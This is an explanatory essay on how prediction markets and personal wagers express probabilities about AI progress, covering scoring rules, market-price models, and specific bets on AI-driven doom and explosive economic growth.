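# Prediction markets and personal wagers as forecasts of AI progress, and their track record

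## How a wager and a market price state a probability

Prediction markets and personal wagers both attach a probability to a statement about the future, and people lose their stake if they are wrong. A prediction market is a venue where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A personal wager is a bet between named people on agreed terms, outside any exchange. People have used both to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), such as which company will have the leading model at the end of a month, when a machine will pass some test, and how soon AI will change the economy. Panels of invited experts and websites that collect probabilities from the public without trading cover many of the same questions.

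In 2007 a group of scholars that included Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026). The markets have since grown large. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them in the United States, puts the 2025 trading volume on registered venues at more than $25 billion in a proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Most of that money is bet on sport, and only a small share on AI. How far anyone should trust the resulting probabilities depends on how well they have matched events. Private wagers are harder to judge, since a bettor may make only two or three, each at a single set of odds.

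### The odds in a private wager

A workable wager needs a claim, stakes, a deadline and a judge. Suppose Ruth bets Tom that a robot will cook a three-course dinner in a stranger's kitchen, without help, before 1 January 2031. Ruth puts up $100, Tom puts up $400, and a cook they both trust will decide who wins. Ruth wins $400 with probability p and loses $100 with probability 1 − p, so she breaks even on average when 400p = 100(1 − p), which gives p = 100/500, or 20%.

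In general, someone who risks 1 to win k breaks even when pk = 1 − p, that is, at

p = 1/(1 + k).

A bet's implied probability is the chance of winning at which the bettor would break even on average. Odds of 4:1 against an event imply 20%, and even odds imply 50%. Someone who risks 9 to win 1 needs a 90% chance of winning to break even.

Neither Ruth nor Tom need believe that the chance is 20%. At these stakes Ruth expects to gain $25 if she puts the chance at 25% and $350 if she puts it at 90%, so she would sign in either case. If both bet to make money, the terms show only that her probability is above 20% and Tom's is below it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, by the statistician Dawid, gives a stronger test, taken from Bruno de Finetti, that pins down a single figure. Your probability for an event is π if you would regard as fair a bet that returns c(A − π), where A is 1 if the event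 happens and 0 if it does not, and c may be positive or negative. Because c can have either sign, you must be equally willing to take either side of the bet at the same odds. An ordinary wager doesn't require this, so it only puts a bound on each person's belief.

### A contract that pays one dollar

If c is one dollar, de Finetti's bet is a contract that costs π dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts of this kind. A trader who pays q dollars for a "Yes" gains 1 − q with probability p and loses q with probability 1 − p, so the expected profit is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, which is zero when the price equals the probability. At a price of $0.20, the trader risks 20 cents to win 80, the same odds as Ruth's. In liquid markets, which have plenty of buyers and sellers, people commonly read a price of $0.60 as a 60% chance, according to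 the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

Every contract still involves two people with opposite views. Polymarket, an exchange where people trade for cash, says a new market gets its first price when one person offers $0.60 for "Yes", another offers $0.40 for "No", and the exchange turns their combined dollar into one "Yes" contract and one "No" contract. The traders set the price between them, whereas the CFTC notes that in legal sports gambling the company typically controls the odds. Ruth and Tom also set their own terms, but those were fixed on the day they shook hands, while a trader can sell before the deadline and the price moves with the news.

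A market's bid is the most that any buyer offers, and its ask is the least that any seller will accept. In Polymarket's own example, the best bid is $0.34 and the best ask is $0.40, and the site displays the midpoint, 37%, though traders may not be able to trade at that price. Buying immediately at 40 cents is profitable on average only if the chance is above 40%, and selling immediately at 34 cents only if it is below 34%, so someone who believes the chance is 36% has no reason to do either. The gap between bid and ask can be wide in a market with few traders. When it exceeds ten cents, Polymarket instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. Even when the gap is narrow, the price can differ noticeably from what traders believe, because their budgets and appetite for risk also affect it.

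### Who takes part, and for what

A figure of 20% can come out of several arrangements that reward people differently.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Source of the probability | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private wager | Two named people, sometimes a few more | The ratio of the stakes | Money and public standing |
| Real-money market (Kalshi, Polymarket) | Anyone whom the exchange admits | The price | Cash |
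| Play-money market (Manifold) | Anyone who signs up | The price | Points and a reputation on the site |
| Crowd platform (Metaculus) | Anyone who signs up | A median or weighted average of stated probabilities | A score, and prize money in some tournaments |
| Expert panel | People whom the organisers invite | Usually the median answer | A fee, a prize or professional standing, depending on the organiser |

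A trader with more money can move a market price further. A crowd platform works more like a poll. Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction", which is the time-weighted median of its forecasters' probabilities. It also publishes a second figure that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. Some expert panels include superforecasters, people selected for their proven accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

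Metaculus rewards relative accuracy. Its *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's Peer score as the average difference between her score and everyone else's on the same question, so the scores on any question sum to zero. In tournaments, prize money is proportional to the square of each forecaster's total score, and those with a negative total get nothing. The crowd's median is more accurate than most individual forecasts, so a forecaster could do well by copying it. To prevent this, Metaculus often hides the median for the first part of a tournament question.

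The venues also differ in who writes the questions. Among the trading sites, only Manifold lets users create their own, according to Asterisk. A researcher with an unusual claim about AI can create a market for it on Manifold or bet on it with a willing colleague, but cannot list it directly on Kalshi.

### Resolution

All these arrangements end in a resolution, which is a decision on whether the event happened, made under rules written in advance. The cook decides Ruth's bet, and on an exchange the contract's published terms determine who gets the dollar. The Congressional Research Service reports that the CFTC's 2026 proposal lists a lack of clear and objective resolution criteria as one ground for finding a contract contrary to the public interest.

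Claims about AI are rarely precise enough to bet on. Two people who bet on "AI will be better than doctors by 2030" could agree on every fact in 2030 and still both say they won, because the claim doesn't specify which doctors, which tasks, what help is allowed or who measures the result. A version that a judge could settle might be: "Before 1 January 2031, a peer-reviewed trial with at least 500 patients will report that an AI system, working alone, reached the correct diagnosis more often than the median participating physician."

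The outcome of the rewritten claim depends on more than how good the systems are. If no hospital runs such a trial, the claim resolves No, however good the systems are. If a trial uses easy cases, the claim may resolve Yes while the systems remain poor at the rest of medicine. A 30% forecast on the rewritten claim is therefore partly a forecast about trials and journals. Exchange contracts have the same problem. Kalshi settles its weekly contracts on which AI is best using rankings from Arena, a site where people vote on models, and Asterisk objects that such votes are not a credible measure of quality.

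A claim that something will happen "before 2031" can resolve Yes on any day until then, but it can usually resolve No only at the end. Yes outcomes will therefore be overrepresented among such bets settled by 2028. Metaculus guards against forecasters exploiting this asymmetry to raise their scores. On the question of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve Yes, and lower the figure later. The site therefore averages scores over the question's whole planned life and counts any days left after an early resolution as zero.

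### Calibration and accuracy

Once questions resolve, one can judge a set of forecasts by its calibration and its accuracy. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In Dawid's example, a forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which he gives 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run. Accuracy is how close each forecast came to what happened. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, as Dawid notes, but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. His forecasts lack sharpness, which is the concentration of a forecast on few outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

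Suppose three people forecast the same ten yes/no questions. The answer turns out to be Yes for four of the first five questions and one of the last five.

| Forecaster | Questions 1–5 | Questions 6–10 | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Omar | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Petra | 99% | 1% | 0.20 | 1.34 |

Ines and Omar are perfectly calibrated on these ten events. Four of the five that Ines put at 80% happened, as did one of the five she put at 20%, and five of Omar's ten happened. Petra is badly overconfident. But ten forecasts are weak evidence of anyone's calibration. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, independently of one another, has only a 41% chance of seeing exactly four of five such events happen, and a 26% chance of seeing three or fewer.

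The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Eight of Ines's forecasts missed by 0.2 and scored 0.04 each, and two missed by 0.8 and scored 0.64 each, for a total of 1.60 and an average of 0.16. The score comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state a probability they didn't believe. He added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those in use today.

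Omar's 0.25 needs care, because a forecaster can earn it without any fault. Suppose an event truly has probability p and the forecaster says p. With probability p she pays (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − p she pays p², so on average she pays

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads gets a Brier score of 0.25. She is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could have done better without knowing more about the coin, but she scores the same as someone who says 50% to everything out of ignorance. It is also easy to score above 0.25, which is worse. Metaculus calculates that someone who picks probabilities at random will average 0.33.

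The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If that probability is p, the score is −log₂ p, in bits, and lower is again better. Ines scores 0.32 bits on each of her eight good forecasts and 2.32 on each of the two bad ones, for an average of 0.72. Petra scores almost 0 on eight forecasts and 6.64 bits on each of the other two, so she does better than Omar by the Brier score but worse by the log score. The Brier score for a single forecast is never more than 1, while the log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score. The sign and the units vary between sources. Metaculus uses the natural logarithm without the minus sign, so higher is better and Omar would get −0.69. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both signs appear in the statistical literature.

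Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best result on average by stating what they believe. Simpler rules often lack this property. Suppose a site awarded points equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to the correct answer. Metaculus calculates that if the question were whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% would earn 0.72 points on average and a false answer of 5% would earn 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer earns more on average.

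The continuous ranked probability score measures the accuracy of a forecast of a date or quantity. It treats the forecast chance that the answer will fall at or below each possible value as a separate yes/no forecast, and averages the Brier scores of those forecasts.

These numbers mean little without the questions they are based on. A person who gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time averages 0.0475 on the Brier score, far better than Ines, and may know nothing beyond the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of forecast situations; otherwise, a difference in scores may reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecasters. Timing also matters, since most questions become easier as the deadline approaches. A market has a price for every day it is open, so an analyst must choose which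 to score. Asterisk used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. A private wager has only the odds from the day it was made, so a fair comparison would use the market's price on that day, for the same claim under the same rules.

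## What bettors and traders are rewarded for

### The range of odds that suits both sides

Suppose Ruth, who bet on the dinner-cooking robot, puts its chance of success at 60%, and Tom puts it at 10%. Together they put $100 into a pot. At odds that imply a 30% chance, Ruth puts in $30 and Tom $70. Ruth expects to gain 0.6 × $70 − 0.4 × $30 = $30, and Tom expects to gain 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $70 = $20. At 55%, Ruth expects to gain $5 and Tom $45. Both expect a profit at any figure between 10% and 60%, and their expected profits always add to $50.

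The odds determine only how Ruth and Tom share that $50, so each has a reason to hide what they believe. If Tom learned that Ruth would go as high as 60%, he could hold out for 59%. The odds they agree on therefore depend on their bargaining as well as their beliefs.

The odds in a wager can differ widely from what a bettor believes. In February 2016 the journalist Steve Pearlstein bet the economist Bryan Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination. Caplan won the bet. Betting markets had given Cruz about a 10% chance at the time, according to Caplan (2016). Even odds imply a 50% chance, but Caplan based his view on the markets, so he had reason to accept much worse odds. Caplan's readers wondered why Pearlstein had not bet on a market instead, where $50 spent on contracts at ten cents each could have won him $450.

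An open offer to bet indicates the least confidence that the person making it has, but not the most. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed that scientists bet on disputed questions, and he imagined Alfred Wegener doing so in 1915 for his theory of continental drift, which his contemporaries thought impossible. If Wegener had offered a token bet at 1–4 odds, he would have committed himself to at least a 20% chance that his theory was right. His critics would have had to accept that figure or bet against it.

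### Paying people to state what they believe

A proper scoring rule can draw out the belief itself. Suppose an organiser pays Ruth one dollar minus the Brier score of her forecast. If she believes p and reports y, her expected payment in dollars is

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when her report matches her belief (y = p). If she believes the probability is 60%, she expects to receive 76 cents for reporting 60%, 75 cents for reporting 50%, and 67 cents for reporting 90%.

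The rule works like a stack of tiny bets, one at every price from 0 to 100 cents. By reporting 60%, Ruth agrees to buy at every price below 60 cents and at none above it. If she reports 90%, she also buys at prices between 60 and 90 cents, which she thinks are too high. If she reports 50%, she misses some bargains. A private wager offers her only one of these prices. The scoring rule does little to discourage small lies. Ruth loses only one cent by reporting 50%, so a modest outside reward could tempt her to do it.

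A prize for first place can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she scores better whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of the prize rises to 80%. Some real contestants think this way. In 2017 the winner of a basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

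Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner by a deterministic rule, honest forecasting can't always be strictly the best strategy. They suggest a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of the prize rises as her score improves relative to the average of the others' scores. Honest forecasts then give her the best chance of winning, though a less accurate rival will sometimes win. Few contests use such a lottery. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, awarded "superforecaster" status to its top 2%, and traders on play-money markets often compete for places on a leaderboard.

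### What a price averages

Manski (2005) worked out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* how a market sets a price if traders care only about their expected profit and each trader is too small to move the price. Under these assumptions, anyone who thinks a contract is underpriced spends their whole budget on it.

Suppose a market has two groups of traders. One has $100 and believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the other has $300 and believes the chance is 20%. At a price of 25 cents, the first group spends its $100 on 400 "Yes" contracts, and the second spends its $300 on 400 "No" contracts at 75 cents each. The numbers of contracts match, so the market's forecast is 25%. The price would be the same if the first group were certain of the event or believed its chance was only 30%, because in either case it would still spend all its money on "Yes".

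In Manski's model, the price equals the share of the money held by traders whose belief is above the price. He shows that the traders' mean belief can then lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price. A price of 50 cents is compatible with a mean belief from 25% to 75%, and a price of 5 cents with one from 0.25% to 9.75%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had picked an extreme case, since cautious people don't stake everything on a slight edge. If traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model caution, the price is exactly their mean belief, with each trader weighted by wealth. The same bets follow from the Kelly rule, which tells a gambler to stake the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets. For a buyer that fraction is (p − π)/(1 − π), and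 for a seller it is (π − p)/π. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive the price from these two formulas. For the two groups above, it is

($100 × 60% + $300 × 20%) / $400 = 30%.

When a "Yes" contract costs 30 cents, the first group bets 43% of its money and gets 143 "Yes" contracts. The second group bets a third of its money, at 70 cents a contract, and gets 143 "No" contracts. So the same beliefs and budgets produce a price of 25% if the bettors are bold and 30% if they follow Kelly. A poll that gave each group one vote would produce 40%.

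Bets also move money towards those who were right. If the event happens, both groups end up with $200, and the price of a second, similar contract would be 40%. If it does not, the first group is left with $57, and the next price would be about 26%. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that wealth shifts between Kelly bettors exactly as Bayes' rule would shift belief between rival theories. Over any series of questions, the market's total log score (in natural logarithms) is worse than the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. Until many questions have settled, though, a trader's influence depends mainly on money made elsewhere.

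Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that the gap between a contract's price and traders' mean belief widens as traders disagree more, and is largest for prices near zero or one dollar. If beliefs span ten percentage points and traders are cautious, the price is typically within one point of the mean. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the more likely winner. Every model Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to these two figures gave a mean belief close to 55%. This is a weak test because it assumes that traders' beliefs match the public's and uses a price near 50 cents, where the models differ least.

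Manski accepts the result for logarithmic traders, but cautions that prices in general depend on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the dispute was beside the point. In Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), he argued that a price can be the best available forecast without being the traders' average belief. That is true, though we can tell only from outcomes whether it is the best. But when traders disagree as sharply as Ruth and Tom do about the robot, the price is a poor guide to what they believe.

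### When an offer to bet is bad news

The traders in these models never ask why somebody wants to take the other side. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, consider people who do ask, and show how the question can stop them from betting. In their example, two people think about a one-dollar bet at even odds. The world is in one of five states, and each person can only partly tell which. With Ruth betting on "Yes" and Tom on "No", the example looks like this:

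| State | Chance of this state and "Yes" | Chance of this state and "No" | What Ruth can tell | What Tom can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the state is 3. Ruth knows only that it is 3 or 4, which gives "Yes" a two-thirds chance. Tom knows only that it is 2 or 3, which gives "No" a two-thirds chance. If neither thinks any further, both sign the bet.

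Suppose each now considers when the other would sign. In state 1 Tom knows the state and refuses, because "Yes" is four times as likely as "No". So if Ruth knew only that the state was 1 or 2, and Tom agreed to bet, she would conclude that it was 2, where she is likely to lose. She therefore refuses in both states. Tom refuses in states 4 and 5 by the same reasoning. Both would sign only in state 3, where the chances are equal. Ruth's chance of winning is then one-half instead of two-thirds, and she will decline if she dislikes risk even slightly.

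Their general theorem is that new private information gives people no reason to trade if they have already made every trade that would benefit both sides, they agree on what any piece of evidence would mean, and it is common knowledge that both sides find the trade acceptable. An economist nicknamed it the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

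The theorem does not rule out every bet. If Ruth and Tom have always disagreed about robots and have never bet on them, the first condition fails, and a bet can look good to both. A wager between an AI enthusiast and a sceptic may be one such bet. People also bet because they want insurance, enjoy gambling or overrate their own judgment. But someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance, and is offered odds that imply 30% by a stranger, should ask what the stranger knows before accepting.

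Milgrom and Stokey ask how information gets into prices if, as their result implies, informed people do not trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theory cannot explain this because it assumes that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. Beygelzimer and colleagues remark that, in practice, people do agree to disagree, and they trade.

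### Who pays for the information

Informed traders can profit only if somebody else is willing to lose, which may be people who trade for fun or insurance, or a sponsor who wants an answer. Hanson tells a story about a foundation that wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino. It spends millions subsidising betting markets on the question and leaves the choice of researchers and methods to others. The market price soon implies a 5% chance that the mass is above a certain level. A laboratory spends about $300,000 over three years on an experiment, finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, and keeps the result secret. By then the market price is 4%. The laboratory quietly bets against the high mass until the price reaches 2.5%, then publishes its result and argues for it. When the price has fallen to 0.7%, the laboratory starts to sell its bets, and it makes $400,000.

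In later work Hanson designed an automated market maker that pays the subsidy by a formula. It always quotes a price, which anyone may move by trading. A trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% receives b × ln(0.8/0.5) if the event happens and pays b × ln(0.5/0.2) if it does not, where the sponsor chooses b. With b at $100, he gains $47 or loses $92, so if he believes the chance is 80% he expects to gain about $19. Because these sums are differences between log scores, a trader who trades only once maximizes his expected gain by moving the price to his own belief.

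When several people trade in turn, most of the payments cancel out, and the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69. The no-trade problem disappears, because an informed trader no longer has to find an opponent who has misjudged the question.

### Whether betting disciplines talk

During the 2012 US election campaign, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning, and later 80.9%. The television host Joe Scarborough said the race was 50–50 and called Silver a joke. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* reports that Silver offered to bet him $1,000, then $2,000, that Obama would win, with the money going to the Red Cross, and that the public editor of the New York Times, Silver's employer, mildly rebuked him. At equal stakes, the bet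 would have shown only that Silver put Obama's chance above 50%. Scarborough could have declined without contradicting himself, because someone who thinks a race is even expects no profit from an even bet.

In *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, Tabarrok (2012) defended Silver and proposed that the New York Times bet part of Silver's salary at the odds from Silver's own model. The newspaper would choose the side at random and tell him which side only after the election (quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*). If the newspaper trades a fixed number of one-dollar contracts, Silver's average gain is zero whatever probability he states. An honest forecast only makes his pay less variable, so the scheme rewards honesty only if he dislikes risk.

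The slogan combines two claims. The first is that the prospect of a bet makes people speak more carefully. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok argues that people who have to agree on a bet's terms make specific claims instead of conveying an attitude. Caplan has made this a personal code, the Bettor's Oath, which Metaculus reproduces beside a set of questions on his own wagers, including one on explosive economic growth from AI. An oath-taker promises: "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Refining and recanting involve no money, and the benefit comes from being challenged. Tabarrok says that even small bets change what people say, but he names no study.

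Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, worried in *Must you bet your views?* (2009) that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied on Econlib that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when given constructive criticism.

The other claim is that a bet shows what someone believes. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2013) gave a counterexample in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. He bet Brad DeLong one pizza dinner against 50 that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015, then bet Patrick Chovanec 25 dinners against one that it would not. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners and owe 25. Otherwise he would win one and lose one. He could not lose overall, whatever he believed about inflation. Taken at face value, the bets implied that DeLong put the chance of inflation above 5% at less than 2% and Chovanec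 put it at more than roughly 4%, and Smith stood to profit from that gap.

A bet can even run against the bettor's opinion. One of Hanson's examples is a business that develops cold fusion and bets that cold fusion is impossible. The bet insures the firm against that possibility, so its owners are gambling only on their own skill. Smith makes the same point about investments, arguing that you would have to see a person's entire portfolio to know what a single bet means.

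Caplan replies, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, that ordinary people keep their money in mental compartments. Someone who bets on inflation is thinking about inflation, and may not have changed their retirement savings in years. Tabarrok adds that many bets are impossible to offset elsewhere, such as one he made with Caplan on how an expert, DeLong, would answer a question. They seem right about most private wagers, which are hard to offset and, at stakes like $50, too small to serve as insurance.

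The more serious difficulty is that the stakes are small. Cowen compares small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. He also notes that they fit awkwardly with Caplan's own theory of "rational irrationality", according to which people become more rational as their private stakes rise. If so, we should learn rather little from a $50 bet.

A common answer is that the real stake is reputation. A reader commenting on Econlib (2010) granted that a professor's willingness to bet in public usually means he puts the claim above about 60%. But reputation also changes the probability at which a bettor breaks even. In Ruth's original bet she risked $100 to win $400, which implies 20%. Suppose a public win is worth another $300 to her and a public loss costs her another $300. She then breaks even at 36%, where 700p = 400(1 − p). If she values the win the same but expects no embarrassment from losing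 a long shot, she breaks even at 12.5%. The implied probability could therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the terms of the bet.

Publicity has the same effect. Smith says he made the first bet largely to draw attention to low inflation and the second so that he could write about it. One of Caplan's readers suspected that Pearlstein, too, was betting to get publicity, though another asked who would want to become known as the loser. When the stakes go to charity, the loser still pays but the winner keeps nothing, so the odds have their usual meaning only for someone who values a dollar for the Red Cross as much as a dollar of her own.

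Refusing to bet is also ambiguous. A person may believe what she said and still decline because the challenger might be better informed, which is rational under Milgrom and Stokey's theorem. Caplan claims on Econlib that people who won't bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about, and that may be true of some of them.

### What they gain by explaining their reasons

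A trader and a private bettor both have reason to keep quiet before they bet. If the trader publishes her evidence first, others will buy and the price will rise before she can buy. If the bettor gives her opponent her best argument, he may ask for better odds or change his mind.

Afterwards their interests differ. The trader can sell before the question settles, so she profits if she persuades others, as Hanson's laboratory did. If Ruth persuades Tom after they sign, she makes no money from it. Her only reward for explaining herself is the credit she will get if she is right. After losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan, Cowen complained that this kind of credit puts winners in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of debate. Caplan quotes him in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, and answers that busy people need some way to rank commentators by accuracy.

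A trader's public argument therefore deserves some suspicion, because she can profit from a false claim if enough people believe it before she sells. Ruth, by contrast, collects Tom's $400 only if the robot cooks the dinner.

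## Bets that pay out late or in an economy changed by AI

The largest claims about AI, that it will multiply economic growth or kill everyone, are the hardest to bet on. Bettors may wait years or decades for a result. By then, economic growth may have made an extra dollar matter little to the winner, or everyone may be dead.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract pays $1 in seven years, everyone is certain that it will pay, and the exchange pays no interest in the meantime. At 4% interest, 76 cents in a savings account would also grow to $1 in seven years, so nobody should pay more than 76 cents for the contract. At that price, the market understates the probability by 24 points. The price of an impossible event can be too high by the same amount. A "No" contract is worth at most 76 cents, so "Yes" can stay at 24 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against it.

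*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds the cost of tying up money to Manski's model of a market. Suppose $1 invested elsewhere would grow to B dollars by the closing date. A trader then buys "Yes" at price π only if she puts the probability above πB, and buys "No" only if she puts it below 1 − (1 − π)B. At 4% a year for seven years, B is 1.32. When "Yes" costs 60 cents, she buys it only if she thinks the chance is above 79%, and buys "No" only if she thinks the chance is below 47%. Traders with estimates in between stay out. That range extends 19 points above the price but only 13 points below it, so "Yes" usually loses more buyers than "No", and the price drifts towards 50 cents.

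Page and Clemen then examined 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 on Intrade, an exchange where people traded for cash. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices differed more from the actual frequencies when more than 100 days remained.

Bank interest can't explain errors that large. At 4% a year, a wait of six months should move a price by about two cents at most. Page and Clemen suggest that traders demand much higher returns because they can't use money locked in one contract to bet on others. Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below would have returned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing from it. Page and Clemen also allow that traders may know more as the closing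 date approaches. No market in their sample lasted two years, so we can only guess at the size of the bias in a contract on the economy of 2033.

The obvious remedy is for exchanges to pay interest on traders' positions. Intrade paid it on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained, perhaps because the rate was too low or because smaller traders got nothing. Exchanges could also lend traders part of their stakes back, but losers might not repay. Adjusting payouts for inflation helps only partly, since it preserves the stake's buying power but doesn't replace the return it could have earned.

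Private bettors can avoid the problem by not paying anything until the bet ends. If Ruth and Tom keep their stakes in their own savings accounts until the robot bet is over, neither loses any interest. Waiting reduces the present value of her $100 and his $400 in the same proportion, so the odds still imply 20%. But each must trust the other to pay.

### A bet on human extinction

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, solved this problem in their 2017 bet by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's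 surface.

Caplan stands to lose $100 or gain $100, which looks like an even bet and an implied 50% chance of doom. But he waits 13 years for his money. Suppose Yudkowsky discounts a payment due in 2030 at a real interest rate (one above inflation) of r a year. If d is the chance of doom, he breaks even when 100 = 200(1 − d)/(1 + r)¹³, which gives

d = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Real interest rate | Implied chance of doom by 2030 |
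|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

So the same $100 and $200 can imply almost any chance of doom up to one-half, depending on the interest rate.

Caplan describes the deal as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", and money does double in 13 years at almost exactly that rate. If the world ends, he loses his savings as well as his winnings, so he only needs to compare the $200 with what his $100 would have grown to if the world survives. His estimate of the chance of doom therefore doesn't affect whether the bet is worth taking. He says he would gladly have covered every other cause of the world's end at the same odds.

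Yudkowsky can also ignore the chance of doom when comparing the bet with a $100 bank loan, because doom would cancel either debt. The bet is better for him only if the bank would charge more than 5.5% above inflation. He may not have cared about the money, because the terms include a statement that he hoped to use Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world.

Caplan later made a second bet of this kind with another pessimist. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he paid $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because the wait is shorter, the same doubling represents a higher interest rate. Neither bet is much evidence about the calibration of people who fear extinction. If they are right, nobody will be left to record it, so any list of results from such bets will contain only wins for the sceptics.

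### Bets on explosive growth

Economic growth is easier to bet on because the winner should survive to be paid. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager that five people agreed to on the social media site X on 15 and 16 August 2026. They bet on whether US real GDP per head (output per person after inflation) will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

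The wager on explosive growth consists of three separate bets, all at 4:1. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it would happen, against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side, against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. These odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth.

The official figure for output per head in some quarter must be at least 15% above the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. If output per head fell from 100 to 88 and then rose to 102 a year later, it would have grown 16% in that year but would be only 2% above its earlier peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people.

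The fast-growth side wins as soon as the government publishes a qualifying figure, but the sceptics can't win before early 2034. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will use the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will settle any dispute. All sums rise with consumer prices. Nobody has deposited money with a third party, so the bettors rely on one another's honour and reputation.

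These stakes partly answer Cowen's complaint that small bets prove little. Tabarrok reprinted the terms in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, where he judged the disagreement genuine and sided with Moll. But the 20% is only a bound on what each bettor believes about a narrow event, not the chance that AI will transform the economy. If GDP per head grew by 14% a year from 2030 to 2033, Americans would end up 69% richer on average, and MacAskill would still lose.

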